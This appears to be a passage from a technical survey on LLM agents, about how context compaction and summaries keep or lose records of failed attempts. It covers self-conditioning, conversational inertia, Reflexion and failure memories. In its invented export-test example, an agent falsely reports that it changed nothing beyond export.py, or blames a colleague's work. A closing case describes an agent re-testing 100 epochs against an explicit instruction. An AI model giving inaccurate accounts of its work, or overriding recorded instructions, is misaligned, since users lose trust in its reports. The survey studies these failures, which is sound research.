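### Would the remedy keep a true record of a failure?

Nobody seems to have tested this, but the question Jev answers gives a good indication. The question is whether an entry contains information such as a value, a name, "a result" or how something behaves, rather than only plans, decisions or interpretations of the task. The table below applies this question to invented entries about the export test.

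| Entry in the summary | Content | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The test still timed out with a limit of 30 seconds | A test result | Kept |
| The new connection pool broke eleven tests | A test result | Kept |
| Do not try the new connection pool again | Only a decision | Deleted |
| Do not try the new connection pool again, because it broke eleven tests | A decision and a test result | Kept |

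A failure record should therefore survive if it includes what happened. This is another reason to record an attempt with its result, since a decision not to repeat the attempt, recorded alone, may look like the summarizer's own opinion.

The judge also rejects entries that have support. In the sample of decisions and open tasks, it recognized only 64.2% of the supported entries, so it would have deleted about a third of them. Many failure records would probably be among the decisions and open tasks, because OpenClaw's summaries have a section for decisions but none for failures. Less was deleted in the main experiments, where 84% to 93% of decisions remained.

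Deleting a correct note can cause an agent to fail. In one AppWorld task, the software removed a note that a text message should go only to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna worked this out again from the user's request, but MiniMax-M3 didn't and failed in two of its three runs. A note about a failed attempt would be harder to replace, because the user's request doesn't contain that information.

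The remedy also can't restore a failure that the summarizer left out. After the first compaction, OpenClaw instructs the summarizer to remove "stale, duplicate, or superseded details" from the earlier summary, which makes such omissions more likely. A summarizer could easily remove a reverted change as superseded.

### Repairing and reporting an earlier mistake

In the invented example, the summary omits that the agent lowered the connection limit from 20 to 5. If the agent later opens the settings file, it will see the 5 but no sign that the value was changed. It may assume the project's developers chose this limit, and so make the tests run one at a time to avoid the timeouts. Or it may raise the limit to 10, which could be enough for the tests but would leave the program with half its original capacity.

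The agent can't report the mistake either. If the user asks whether it changed anything besides export.py, it will probably answer no. That answer would be false, but the agent wouldn't intend to deceive, because the answer would be consistent with everything in its context. Even if the agent found and corrected the low limit, it might report that the problem existed before it started, and the user might then look for the cause in a colleague's work.

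This argument rests on an invented case. No one seems to have published an experiment in which agents were asked, after a compaction, what mistakes they had made or which changes they had left behind. Kwon's main experiment comes closest; it tested whether models could correct an earlier error after someone pointed it out.

In one of the arithmetic problems, a model has to add the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. A planted note lists the pens at $27 instead of $18, so the model arrives at $55. Several more turns reuse the wrong figure. A new session then begins with only a short memory of the first, and the user points out that the subtotal for the pens is wrong.

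Kwon varied what the memory contained. When it included the items and prices, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right total in 99% of cases and Grok 4.3 in all of them. When it included only the wrong total, neither model ever gave the right one. As Kwon acknowledges, this failure follows from the design, because nobody can recalculate the total without the prices.

Llama and Grok both declined to answer when their memory was empty. When it contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of cases and Grok in 57%, instead of correcting the error. Four of the eight models that Kwon tested gave more wrong answers with the wrong total than with an empty memory. The other four, all from OpenAI or Anthropic, declined in both situations.

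But the models could decline only because they could answer in free text. When the software required a number, the OpenAI and Anthropic models repeated the wrong total in 72% to 100% of cases. This matters for agents because their tools often have required fields.

Kwon found a similar pattern on τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, using 12 cases in which a customer wanted to exchange or modify an item. Across eight models, the agent chose the right action after a correction in 76% of trials if its memory included the options the customer had requested, and in 6% if it included only the mistaken exchange. Kwon then required the models to act with only the mistaken exchange in memory. When they could transfer the customer to a person, the four most capable models did so in 85% to 100% of trials. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made a wrong exchange in 79% of trials, Grok 4.3 in 92%, and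 Claude Opus 4.8 in 4%. An agent that has lost the record of a mistake may therefore still avoid harm if it has a way to say that it lacks the information.

These results probably overstate how often real summaries make errors impossible to correct. Kwon planted the errors and built the main memories from a template designed to leave out the prices. When Llama wrote an ordinary summary, it corrected the arithmetic in 38% of cases. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the summary, Llama corrected the arithmetic in 88%, because Sonnet usually kept the prices.

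In another respect, the experiment was easier than the agent's situation in the example, because a user told Kwon's models what was wrong. The agent with the wrong connection limit would first have to discover the error. Even if a user told it that the limit was too low, it would need to know the original value of 20, or find it in a backup or the documentation, to restore it.

### Tracing a loss through a stored trajectory

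If the software stores the complete trajectory, someone else can find the mistake after the agent no longer has a record of it. *TrajectoryDB* (Zheng and Yang, 2027) proposes a database for such trajectories. One intended use is to reconstruct what an agent's context contained before each compaction, so that a developer can identify which compaction removed a particular fact. The paper presents a design and does not test how well this diagnosis works.

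To illustrate the method, suppose the example run went through three compactions and the first summary, unlike the one shown earlier, still included the connection limit.

| Stored text | What it contains about attempt B |
|---|---|
| Full history | The command that changed the limit from 20 to 5, and the later restoration of the source files |
| First summary | "Tried a new pool and lowered the limit from 20 to 5, then restored the source files" |
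| Second summary | "Tried a new pool and reverted it" |
| Third summary | Nothing |

The developer finds the original command in the full history and then checks the summaries in order. The limit appears in the second compaction's input but not in its output, so it was lost at that step. The third compaction removed the rest of the attempt. If the developer had looked only at the last summary, everything would have seemed to disappear at once.

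This comparison requires the exact text that the summarizer received. If the software had already masked an old output, the summarizer never received it and could not have kept it. The stored record should include the input to every model call, along with the history and the summaries. This comparison isn't possible with OpenAI's encrypted summaries.

Finding where a fact disappeared doesn't establish that its loss caused a later failure. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) warns that a task may fail after a compaction because a tool timed out, or because the agent ignored information it still had. Jarmak recommends recording whether the summary omitted the necessary information, changed its meaning or buried it among irrelevant details. The developer can then change one rule in the summarizer's instruction, rebuild the summary from the same stored history and run the task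 several times with each version of the summary.

Jarmak's example is a wrapper, a piece of code that lets older software keep working. The history shows that one service still needs the wrapper if developers have to return to an earlier version of the program. The summary omits this, and the agent recommends deleting the wrapper. If a revised summarization rule keeps this fact and the agent then usually leaves the wrapper alone, the omission probably caused the recommendation. This is engineering guidance, and Jarmak reports no experiment measuring how often it succeeds.

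Complete records also have drawbacks. They can contain personal data or passwords, and Jarmak notes that some organizations can't lawfully or safely keep them. They also help only if someone reads them, and a user who is told that the agent fixed the export test has no reason to search hours of history for a changed setting. Software could do part of this checking by listing every file the agent changed and comparing the list with the agent's final report. In the example, the list would include the settings file even though the agent no longer knew it had changed it.

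## Can forgetting errors help an agent?

An agent that loses the record of a failure may repeat the failure or leave its effects in place. Keeping the record can also do harm, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a history full of mistakes can lead to more of them. Developers therefore disagree about whether a model should see its own errors.

### Opposite advice from Manus and OpenAI

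*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes lessons from building Manus, a general-purpose agent. One is to leave failed actions and their error messages in the context. Ji argues that a model that sees a failed action and its result becomes less likely to choose similar actions, and that erasing the failure removes the evidence the model needs to adapt. Ji bases this on the team's experience, which includes rebuilding the software four times, and gives no measurements. Ji also doesn't claim that the lessons hold everywhere.

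OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a developer guide that the company has since archived, recommends summaries partly because they can correct or omit earlier mistakes, which keeps a wrong fact from spreading from turn to turn. The guide reports no experiment testing this, and it warns that a wrong fact that gets into the summary can mislead the agent from then on.

The two positions are close in practice, because both sides want the agent to have information about failures. They differ on whether it should see the failure itself or only a description. OpenAI's sample instruction, written for a customer support agent, has a section for the steps tried and their results, including error codes. The sample summary about a broken router lists error 42 as the result of the factory reset. Ji warns that models imitate their context. When Manus reviews a batch of 20 résumés, it often repeats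 similar actions, so the developers vary the wording and format of the history to break the pattern.

### Self-conditioning

The best-known evidence that forgetting errors can help comes from a deliberately simple task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −32, the right answer is 25. The task requires no planning, and all but the smallest of the seven open models tested were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

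To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors weren't counted again. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduces accuracy. Accuracy was lower still when some earlier answers were wrong, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

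Even a small effect of this kind matters in a long run. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the chance of H correct steps in a row is pᴴ. Setting this to one half gives

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right with probability 0.99 has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps in a row without an error. If errors in the context lowered that probability to 0.98, it would have the same chance of completing only about 34.

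Larger models had the same problem. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but did worse when the history contained planted errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to predict the likely continuation of a text, which after a series of mistakes is another mistake.

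Reasoning before answering did help. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in their earlier answers, even when all of them were wrong. However, their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they may have escaped the errors by not using that part of the history. An agent usually can't do this, because it has to know what its earlier actions did. Prompting was less effective. Gemma3 models prompted to write out their steps still showed self-conditioning. Telling them to check the previous total first helped in early turns, but the longer answers filled the context window sooner.

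### Why a short window helped

Sinha and colleagues also tested forgetting directly by showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns. The shorter this window was, the longer the model stayed accurate.

The task is unusually well suited to this remedy. To calculate the next total, the model needs only the dictionary, the new word and the latest total. Such a process is called Markovian, which means that the next state depends only on the current one. Knowing that the total was wrong at turn 40 also doesn't help the model with the addition at turn 100. In the invented export test, however, the agent learned from attempt A that the program was running out of connections, and a window of a few turns would have deleted that lesson. Sinha and colleagues themselves say that a fixed window only works for tasks that don't depend on distant parts of the history.

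A short window removes errors but also shortens the text, so the gain could come from either. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model behaves better in a short context, which would make compaction useful even if the history contained no mistakes. The experiment with planted errors is better evidence for self-conditioning than the gain from a short window, because it changed the errors and kept the number of turns the same.

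It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in real agents' work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that agents did this in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They made these judgements by hand, and an agent may also repeat mistakes because it can't find a better approach.

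### Conversational inertia

Agents also imitate turns that contain no error. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured models' attention to each part of their input. As a conversation grew, attention to the model's own earlier responses rose steadily, while attention to the environment's replies stayed about the same. Some of the attention to earlier responses went to matching positions. When the model wrote the tenth token of a response, for example, it attended unusually strongly to tokens near the tenth place in its earlier responses. This looks like copying, a tendency the researchers call conversational inertia, though they don't claim to have proved that it causes poor results.

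In a maze experiment, the agent always started from the same position, but the researchers planted four earlier moves in its history, either a sensible route (left, left, up, up) or a pointless loop (right, left, right, left). With the loop in its history, an agent that saw only its six latest turns reached the goal in only 3.1% of runs. The planted moves dropped out of this window after a few steps, but by then the agent had copied them, and the copies kept the pattern going. A sliding window can therefore fail to remove a bad habit, even though it helped with the running total.

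Wan and colleagues had more success with clipping, which lets the history grow to 12 turns and then deletes all but the latest one. Right after the deletion, the agent has almost nothing to imitate. With clipping, it reached the goal in 32.8% of runs after the same bad start. The table shows average scores over eight simulated environments, including puzzles, word games, household tasks and shopping. The last column shows the scores when the software also added a summary of the deleted turns. GPT-4o mini and the two small open models are all old, and Qwen3-8B ran with thinking turned off.

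| Model | Full history | Six latest turns | Clipping | Clipping with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The summaries added nothing to the average score, and Wan and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of summarizing comes from deleting old turns, whatever the summary contains. In one household run, for example, the agent got an unexpected result, concluded that the task was unsolvable and kept issuing the command "exit" until clipping removed the turns where it had reached that conclusion.

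However, clipping deletes successful turns as well as failed ones and shortens the text, so these gains don't show that forgetting errors in particular helps. Clipping can also remove information the agent needs. GPT-4o mini did best with its full history on the household tasks and in the shop, and Wan and colleagues describe household tasks in which an agent has to remember which places it has already searched.

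### Summaries and early answers

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tested how summaries affect an agent's decision to stop. An agent searched the web to answer 128 difficult questions, twice each, and could answer at any time before reaching its step limit. Whenever the history reached 12 turns, the software deleted either all of it or all but the six latest turns, with or without adding a summary.

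| What remained after each deletion | Questions answered correctly | Answered before the limit | Accuracy of these early answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| A summary | 27.7% | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Six latest turns | 29.3% | 30.9% | 61.0% |
| Six latest turns and a summary | 28.1% | 30.8% | 63.3% |

With only a summary, the agent answered early more than twice as often as with no history, and its early answers were much less accurate. Wan and colleagues suspect that errors in the summary misled the agent when it had no original turns to check them against. When the agent could also see six recent turns, the summary had almost no effect on how often it answered early.

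The result is less alarming than it first looks because the overall score did not fall. Multiplying the last two columns shows that the agent with only a summary gave correct early answers to about 24% of all questions, compared with 16% when it had nothing. Accuracy may have dropped partly because the agent answered harder questions early instead of searching until the limit and then guessing. But it also gave wrong early answers to about 40% of all questions, up from 13%. A user who takes an early answer as a sign of confidence would therefore be misled much more often.

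Wan and colleagues then read the summaries from 15 failed runs. Ten presented something uncertain as definite. Seven left out critical information about a path that had failed, and seven left out a key finding, so failures were lost no more often than findings. This is a direct count of lost failures, but the sample is tiny. A summary may therefore free an agent from its old habits while also removing warnings it needed.

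### Seeing an error or reading about it

The advice from Manus and the evidence on self-conditioning would be compatible if an error's effect on the model depended on how the error was recorded. The original actions and outputs show the model a pattern to continue, while a short statement that they were an error, and why, teaches the same lesson without an example to imitate. On this view, an agent should replace the original actions and outputs with such a statement.

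There is good evidence that raw traces can do harm even when the model reasons at length. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models difficult mathematics, science and programming problems and puzzles, with one or two wrong solutions presented as drafts. They told the models to check each draft before solving the problem. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

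| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4% | 61.5% | 51.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The two strongest models lost only a few points on this competition and none on some of the others, while the open models lost far more. The researchers also measured the similarity between solutions to a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24. The solutions models wrote after seeing a wrong draft resembled that draft more closely than solutions written without it.

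These results limit the claim that thinking removes self-conditioning, since Qwen3-32B is among the models that did badly. A likely reason for the difference is that models in the running-total task could ignore their earlier answers, whereas here they had to examine the draft. The drafts also came from the three open models that had done best on each task, so most models were reading another model's mistakes. Moving an error out of the agent's own turns is evidently not enough if the agent can still see the faulty reasoning.

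Even when the prompt included an explicit warning that the draft was wrong and should not be copied, accuracy fell well below the level without a draft on nearly all the tasks. Cheng and colleagues also looked at only the attempts in which the model itself had correctly rejected the draft. In these cases the Nemotron models recovered, and sometimes did better than without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did far worse. Having a model rewrite or filter the drafts first helped but did not fully restore the original accuracy.

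This result supports the idea that traces are harmful, but it comes from testing a labelled trace, not a statement that replaces one. The tasks also favour leaving errors out, because a model can learn little from a wrong proof that it couldn't work out for itself. An agent's failed command, however, often reveals a fact about the environment, such as which tests depend on the old connection pool.

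### When the effects of an error remain

Forgetting a mistake doesn't reverse its effects, as with the connection limit in the export test. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested what an agent's history should contain when those effects remain. They stopped agents at 319 points where one had entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for an event. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each took over from these points with the same plan but different versions of the history. The researchers measured how many of the next two or three open entries were right at the end.

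The models got 66% of the entries right when the error stayed in the history with a note that identified it and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when the note was uninformative but the same length. When the history was rewritten so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the share fell to 44%, from 50% with the unedited history, even though the rewritten version no longer contained a bad example.

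So a truthful statement can help even when the raw trace is still there. But the note included the correct value, and the wrong entry was usually one the researchers scored. Much of the 15-point gain may therefore come from the supplied answer, whereas a typical failure record contains only what didn't work.

Pakhomov and colleagues ran another experiment in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps mentioned earlier. After an agent had changed some data, they either kept the success message or replaced it with a failure message. Separately, they either kept the change or undid it. The table shows how often the same two models completed the task.

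| Message in the history | Change undone | Change in place |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The true message gave the better result in both situations. OpenAI's "clean room" is therefore risky if a mistake is corrected in the summary but not in the agent's files, for instance if the summary gives the maximum number of connections as 20 when the settings file still has 5. A false or outdated report of failure also does harm, so keeping every failure in the summary isn't always safe.

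### Errors that carry forward

Some errors spread even when the agent doesn't imitate them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that treat a wrong intermediate result, such as a faulty table, as correct and build on it, so that everything after it is consistent but wrong. A longer list of failed attempts wouldn't prevent this, because the agent needs the correct result.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested such a correction with Qwen3-8B, again without thinking. The model processed a list of records and numbered each one, making no mistakes in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by 10, and in all 20 runs the model went on counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true number came before every later message, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps.

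A single reminder was less reliable. In a harder version, irrelevant text before every message caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs, and Serval gave one reminder after the first error. In five of these runs the count never recovered, and in four others it recovered but later went wrong again. A reminder before every message prevented all counting errors. A true statement can outweigh a wrong trace, but one sentence in a summary may not be enough if the trace is still in the context. Compaction has an advantage because it can add the statement and remove the trace together.

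### Comparing the trace, the record and silence

None of these experiments compares a short failure record with both the raw trace it would replace and no information. The closest results conflict with each other. Pakhomov and colleagues describe a study by Gumaan in which very small models were more likely to choose a failed call again if the history contained the call and its error than if it contained neither. That test scored only the next action, though. When the models carried out whole tasks, those that retried from a clean history repeated the failed call most often.

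Researchers could make a direct comparison using Pakhomov and colleagues' method of restoring an agent's exact situation. They would collect many real failed attempts and continue from each with several versions of the history. For the new connection pool in the export test, the versions would be as follows.

| Version | What the history contains about the attempt |
|---|---|
| Raw trace | Every command and output, from installing the pool to restoring the source files |
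| Failure record | "Replaced the connection pool. Eleven tests that rely on the old pool failed. Source files restored, but the maximum number of connections is still 5 instead of 20." |
| Trace and record | Both of the above |
| Silence | Nothing |

The settings file would contain the 5 in every version. The researchers would count how often the agent tried the pool again and how often it made a similar mistake, and check whether it restored the limit and finished the task. The record should not include the solution, or the test would again measure how much it helps to be given the answer.

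The test should control for length separately, because the raw trace might be a hundred times as long as the record. It should run each shorter version once as it is and once with text added to match the raw trace's length. Neither comparison is enough alone, because the added text itself affects performance, as Serval's counting errors show. The test should also run each version with thinking on and off, since the evidence for self-conditioning is strongest with thinking off.

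If the proposed reconciliation is right, agents with the failure record will repeat the attempt less often than agents with either the raw trace or nothing. If agents with the raw trace do equally well, imitation is not a serious problem for that model, and the only drawback of Manus's advice is the space it takes up. If agents with nothing do best, even a short mention makes the agent more likely to repeat the failed approach. Detecting a fall in repetition from 30% to 20% with the usual standards (80% power at the 5% level) would require about 290 runs of each version, each starting from a different failed attempt.

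## Does remembering a failure stop an agent from repeating it?

Keeping failed attempts in a summary is only worthwhile if agents use them, and the evidence that they do is mixed. In one set of experiments, agents that remembered a failed attempt repeated it about as often as agents that didn't. In another, short written records seem to have led agents to solutions they had missed. The usefulness of a record appears to depend largely on whether it gives the right cause of the failure.

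### Retrying a puzzle after a dead end

In *LongPuzzleBench*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had agents play puzzle games by looking at screenshots and clicking. In one game, Bolt Unscrew, screws hold boards in place, and the player removes the boards by moving screws to empty holes, of which there are only a few. A move that releases a board can open another hole, but a move that releases nothing just fills one. Once all the holes are full, the level is lost and the player has to restart it. The game gives no notice of the loss, and further moves have no effect.

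The researchers took cases in which an agent had reached such a dead end and restarted the level. They ran new attempts from each restart, changing only what the agent's context included about the failed attempt.

| Memory | What the agent had from the failed attempt |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| History | The history as the software normally keeps it, including a summary |
| Failure summary | The same amount of text, but with the agent's own account of its actions and their results, the suspected causes, the current state and a plan for the next attempt |

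GPT-5.6 Sol retried each of 24 failures three times, once with each kind of memory, for a total of 72 attempts. A smaller follow-up added 54 attempts by Sol and two other GPT-5.6 models. None of the 126 attempts completed the level, and 79% of retries ended in the same dead end as before. In the follow-up, agents returned to the dead end in 12 of 18 attempts without memory, 16 of 18 with the history and 15 of 18 with the failure summary. These differences could be due to chance, but they give no sign that memory helped.

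The lack of any success is only weak evidence that memory didn't help, because each attempt lasted at most five minutes and these levels are hard. In the main benchmark, Sol cleared only two of the eight hard Bolt Unscrew levels in an hour. If no agent could have finished in five minutes, the completion rate can't show whether memory helped. The repetition rate is more informative, because an agent could have avoided the old dead end without completing the level.

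### A record of actions without their cause

Memory may have made so little difference because the summaries missed the cause of the failure. All 24 summaries that Sol wrote in the main experiment attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, such as a click that did not register. None identified that the free holes had run out or proposed a different plan, and 15 included instructions to continue the failed plan in the next attempt.

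The first hard level, which has 24 boards, shows what such a summary misses. The agent and a known solution both begin by removing four boards in three moves, which leaves two free holes. The solution's next move releases three more boards and opens a hole. The agent instead fills both remaining holes and gets stuck with 20 boards still attached. It took this path in 10 of 12 retries.

The agent's mistake was using up the free holes without releasing a board. A list of its actions would end later, with a screw that did not move. An agent reading that list would likely conclude that it should click more carefully, and would soon fill the same holes again. A summary that included the cause would have shown which moves needed to change.

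Sol may sometimes have lacked the information to find the cause. Many of the histories ended before the final screen of the dead end, although in several of them earlier screens already showed the holes filled. But Sol also misread dead ends that were visible on the screen. When it continued from 24 boards that were already lost, it blamed a missed click in 16 runs and got back to a playable board in only 8. Adding one sentence saying that the board could not be completed and needed recovery raised the number of recoveries to 23. Hints of this kind did not improve later play, though. Of 45 runs that recovered after one, 34 reached another dead end and none completed the level.

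Zhang and colleagues did not test a summary that named the right cause, so we don't know how much it would have helped. In a related experiment, they gave Sol a card with the rules of each game. The share of rules it could state correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. An agent may know that it needs a free hole and still fail to predict which move will use up the last one. For 28 of 55 moves that ended a level this way, the agent said it chose the move because it would release a board.

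People can apparently learn this faster, though this comparison covers only one person and one run. On another level, a human player and GPT-6 Astra both hit a dead end on their first attempt by filling all four free holes without removing a board. The human changed the opening, removed 12 of the 14 boards on the second attempt and cleared the level on the third. Astra, which could also write and run code in this run, reached the same dead end in its first five attempts and cleared the level on the eighth.

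### Records of negative knowledge

*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) reports better results with agents that do scientific research. After each failed attempt, a separate curator agent reads the attempt's code, output and notes, and writes a short record. Before proposing an experiment, the next agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason.

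| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Attempted route | What the agent tried |
| Observation | What happened |
| Layer | Whether the implementation, the communication or the method failed |
| Scope | Whether the failure is local, holds under certain conditions or is general |
| Degree | How the evidence stands, such as contradicted, partial or inconclusive |
| Action | Retry, change the method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
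| Risk | How serious the consequences are, from a minor omission to false progress |
| Rationale | Why the route failed |
| Recommended alternative | What to try instead |

The curator has to choose from a fixed list for each of the five fields from layer to risk, so it can't leave open whether a failure applies to one case or to all of them.

Wang tested the records with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 scientific programming tasks that software can grade. The memory column shows how much text about earlier failures went into the next attempt. The last column also includes the failed attempts and the writing of the record.

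| What the next attempt received | Tasks passed | Memory, in tokens | Typical total per task, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain retry) | 31.6% | None | Not reported |
| One record of one failed attempt | 36.8% | 296 | 53,000 |
| Code and output of earlier attempts, over three rounds | 44.7% | 1,109 | 56,000 |
| One record distilled from three failed rounds | 47.4% | 795 | 101,000 |

The first attempt also passed 31.6%, so retrying alone did not improve the result. But with 38 tasks, these percentages represent 12, 14, 17 and 18 tasks. With a single record, the agent passed two more tasks than with a plain retry. Even if those were the only two results that changed, two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

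The distilled record led to one more solved task than the raw feedback, but with an additional attempt. It also required far more tokens overall, because the curator used about 27,000 to write it. Wang argues that this is worthwhile when several agents use the same record. For a single retry, the record saves only about 300 tokens of memory, far fewer than the curator used.

A distilled record helped in one task, where an agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. In each of three rounds with raw feedback, the agent trained a neural network and ran out of time, even after it changed the training settings in the second round and used a smaller network in the third. The curator recognized all three attempts as variants of one failed approach, which required too much computation for the available processor, and recommended a simple linear regression. The next agent used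 it and passed.

### Warnings and solutions

In a second study, agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated a pair of equations that describe how a current and a wave affect each other. Earlier experiments had produced 15 records of what worked and 43 of what didn't. The agents then attempted three new tasks, with up to three rounds each.

| Records available | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 3 |
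| Positive only | 1 of 3 |
| Negative only | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 3 of 3 |

Of the six runs with no records or only negative ones, three succeeded, and all three had records. If records made no difference, that split would occur one time in 20. This suggests that negative records help, but the test is tiny. The comparison between positive and negative records is harder to interpret, because the agents had almost three times as many negative ones. Wang's explanation is that a method that works on one equation often fails on a related one, and that negative records show where this happens.

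The negative records also included advice on what to do. In one task, a steep front meets a wave, and the calculation becomes unstable unless the agent adds artificial smoothing. A negative record gave an amount of smoothing that had already worked for exactly the same front. Wang notes that without this value the agent would have had no guide to what works. The curator also proposed the linear regression in the first study. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the advice, as in the experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues where the note about an error included the correct value. To measure the effect of remembering the failure itself, Wang would have to repeat the tests with the recommendations removed from the records.

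### Who writes the record

Wang has a separate curator work from what an attempt left behind, because an agent may describe its own failed attempt as a near miss. The Bolt Unscrew summaries show this problem. The agent mistook a lost board for a missed click, then repeated the mistake in the summary it wrote.

However, Wang did not compare the curator with an agent that writes its own records in the same format. The puzzle summaries already had places for suspected causes and a new plan, so a good template is not enough. The tasks also differ, because a program that times out or stops with an error gives the curator a clear starting point, while Bolt Unscrew gives no message at all. A separate curator given only the same screenshots and click history might also have blamed the clicks.

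### Written reflection since Reflexion

Reflexion, a method that Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, popularized the idea of learning from written accounts of failure. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent attempts a task and an evaluator, such as a set of tests, checks the result. If the attempt fails, the agent writes a short reflection on what went wrong and starts the next attempt with that reflection in its context. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Reflexion reached 91%, compared with 67% for the baseline.

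A fair comparison must give the baseline the same number of attempts, because a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. *VRL-Bench* (2026) compared Reflexion with plain retries in six settings, allowing up to six attempts per task with each method. Reflexion solved more tasks in four settings and fewer in two. The largest gain was for GPT-5.4 nano in a simulated shop, where it solved 55% of tasks with Reflexion and 39% with plain retries. Another model did worse with Reflexion in the same shop, solving 46% of tasks compared with 50% with plain retries.

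*DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms for optimization problems, helps explain when reflection works. In the 119 cases where the first attempt failed, one retry with reflection solved 94 and one retry from scratch solved 67. Reflection's advantage was greatest when the feedback identified the defect, such as an unproven claim that a solution was optimal. When the feedback showed only that the result missed the target, the model had little information to reflect on. GPT-6 Luna, whose failures were mostly of this kind, solved 75 of 81 problems within three attempts with reflection and 76 with plain retries. The overall gap also shrank as the number of attempts grew. After ten attempts, models had solved 970 of 972 cases with reflection and 963 with plain retries, so much of the benefit was in reaching a solution in fewer attempts.

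*R³L* (2026), which uses reflection to train models, likewise reports that gains depend on how easy an error is to diagnose. In its two case studies, the useful reflections changed the model's whole approach. In one, a counting problem, the model had misread "but not both" and kept adjusting its arithmetic until a reflection identified the misreading.

Reflection can also raise success rates while most errors recur. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection improved results on an open-ended task for every model tested, yet 85% of 567 attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure, more than chance would predict. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) describes an agent that added a lesson to its memory after each failure. Over 500 tasks it failed 142 times, and 115 of these failures closely resembled a later one. Without a comparison run that had no lessons, we can't tell how many repeats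 the lessons prevented. A lesson about one formula may also be of little use for another, even if the descriptions of the two errors look similar.

### Systems with a failure memory

Some agent systems store failures separately from the conversation. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of web search agents that share a memory of failures, so that one agent doesn't repeat a search that another has exhausted. Each entry contains the type of failure, a signature that identifies the action within its task, advice on what to do, how many times the failure has occurred and when it last occurred. The types include uninformative searches, inaccessible websites and rejected claims. If the same failure happens again, the software raises the count and strengthens the advice not to retry.

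SearchOS scored better than five other systems on two benchmarks, but its results don't show whether the failure memory contributed, because the researchers never ran the system with only that memory removed. They did test changes to the table structure, the scheduling and the library of search skills.

Two other projects ran such a test. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, with memories of both successes and failures.

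| Memories available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Failures only | 83.8% |
| Successes only | 86.8% |
| Both | 96.3% |

Each kind of memory helped a great deal alone, and using them together helped more. *Learning from Failures* (2026) also found that removing failure memory consistently lowered results for small models on airline customer service and the simulated apps of AppWorld. Both systems carry lessons from earlier tasks to later ones. Their results support recording failures, but neither study tested whether a failure recorded in a compaction summary helps the agent finish the same task.

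### Ignoring a correct record

An agent can have a correct record of a failure and still repeat it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent whose project instructions included the sentence "100 epochs causes overfitting—do not re-test". An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a model overfits when it learns that data too closely to do well on new data. Across several runs, the agent still tested 100 epochs at least six times, arguing that the context was now different, and the model overfitted each time.

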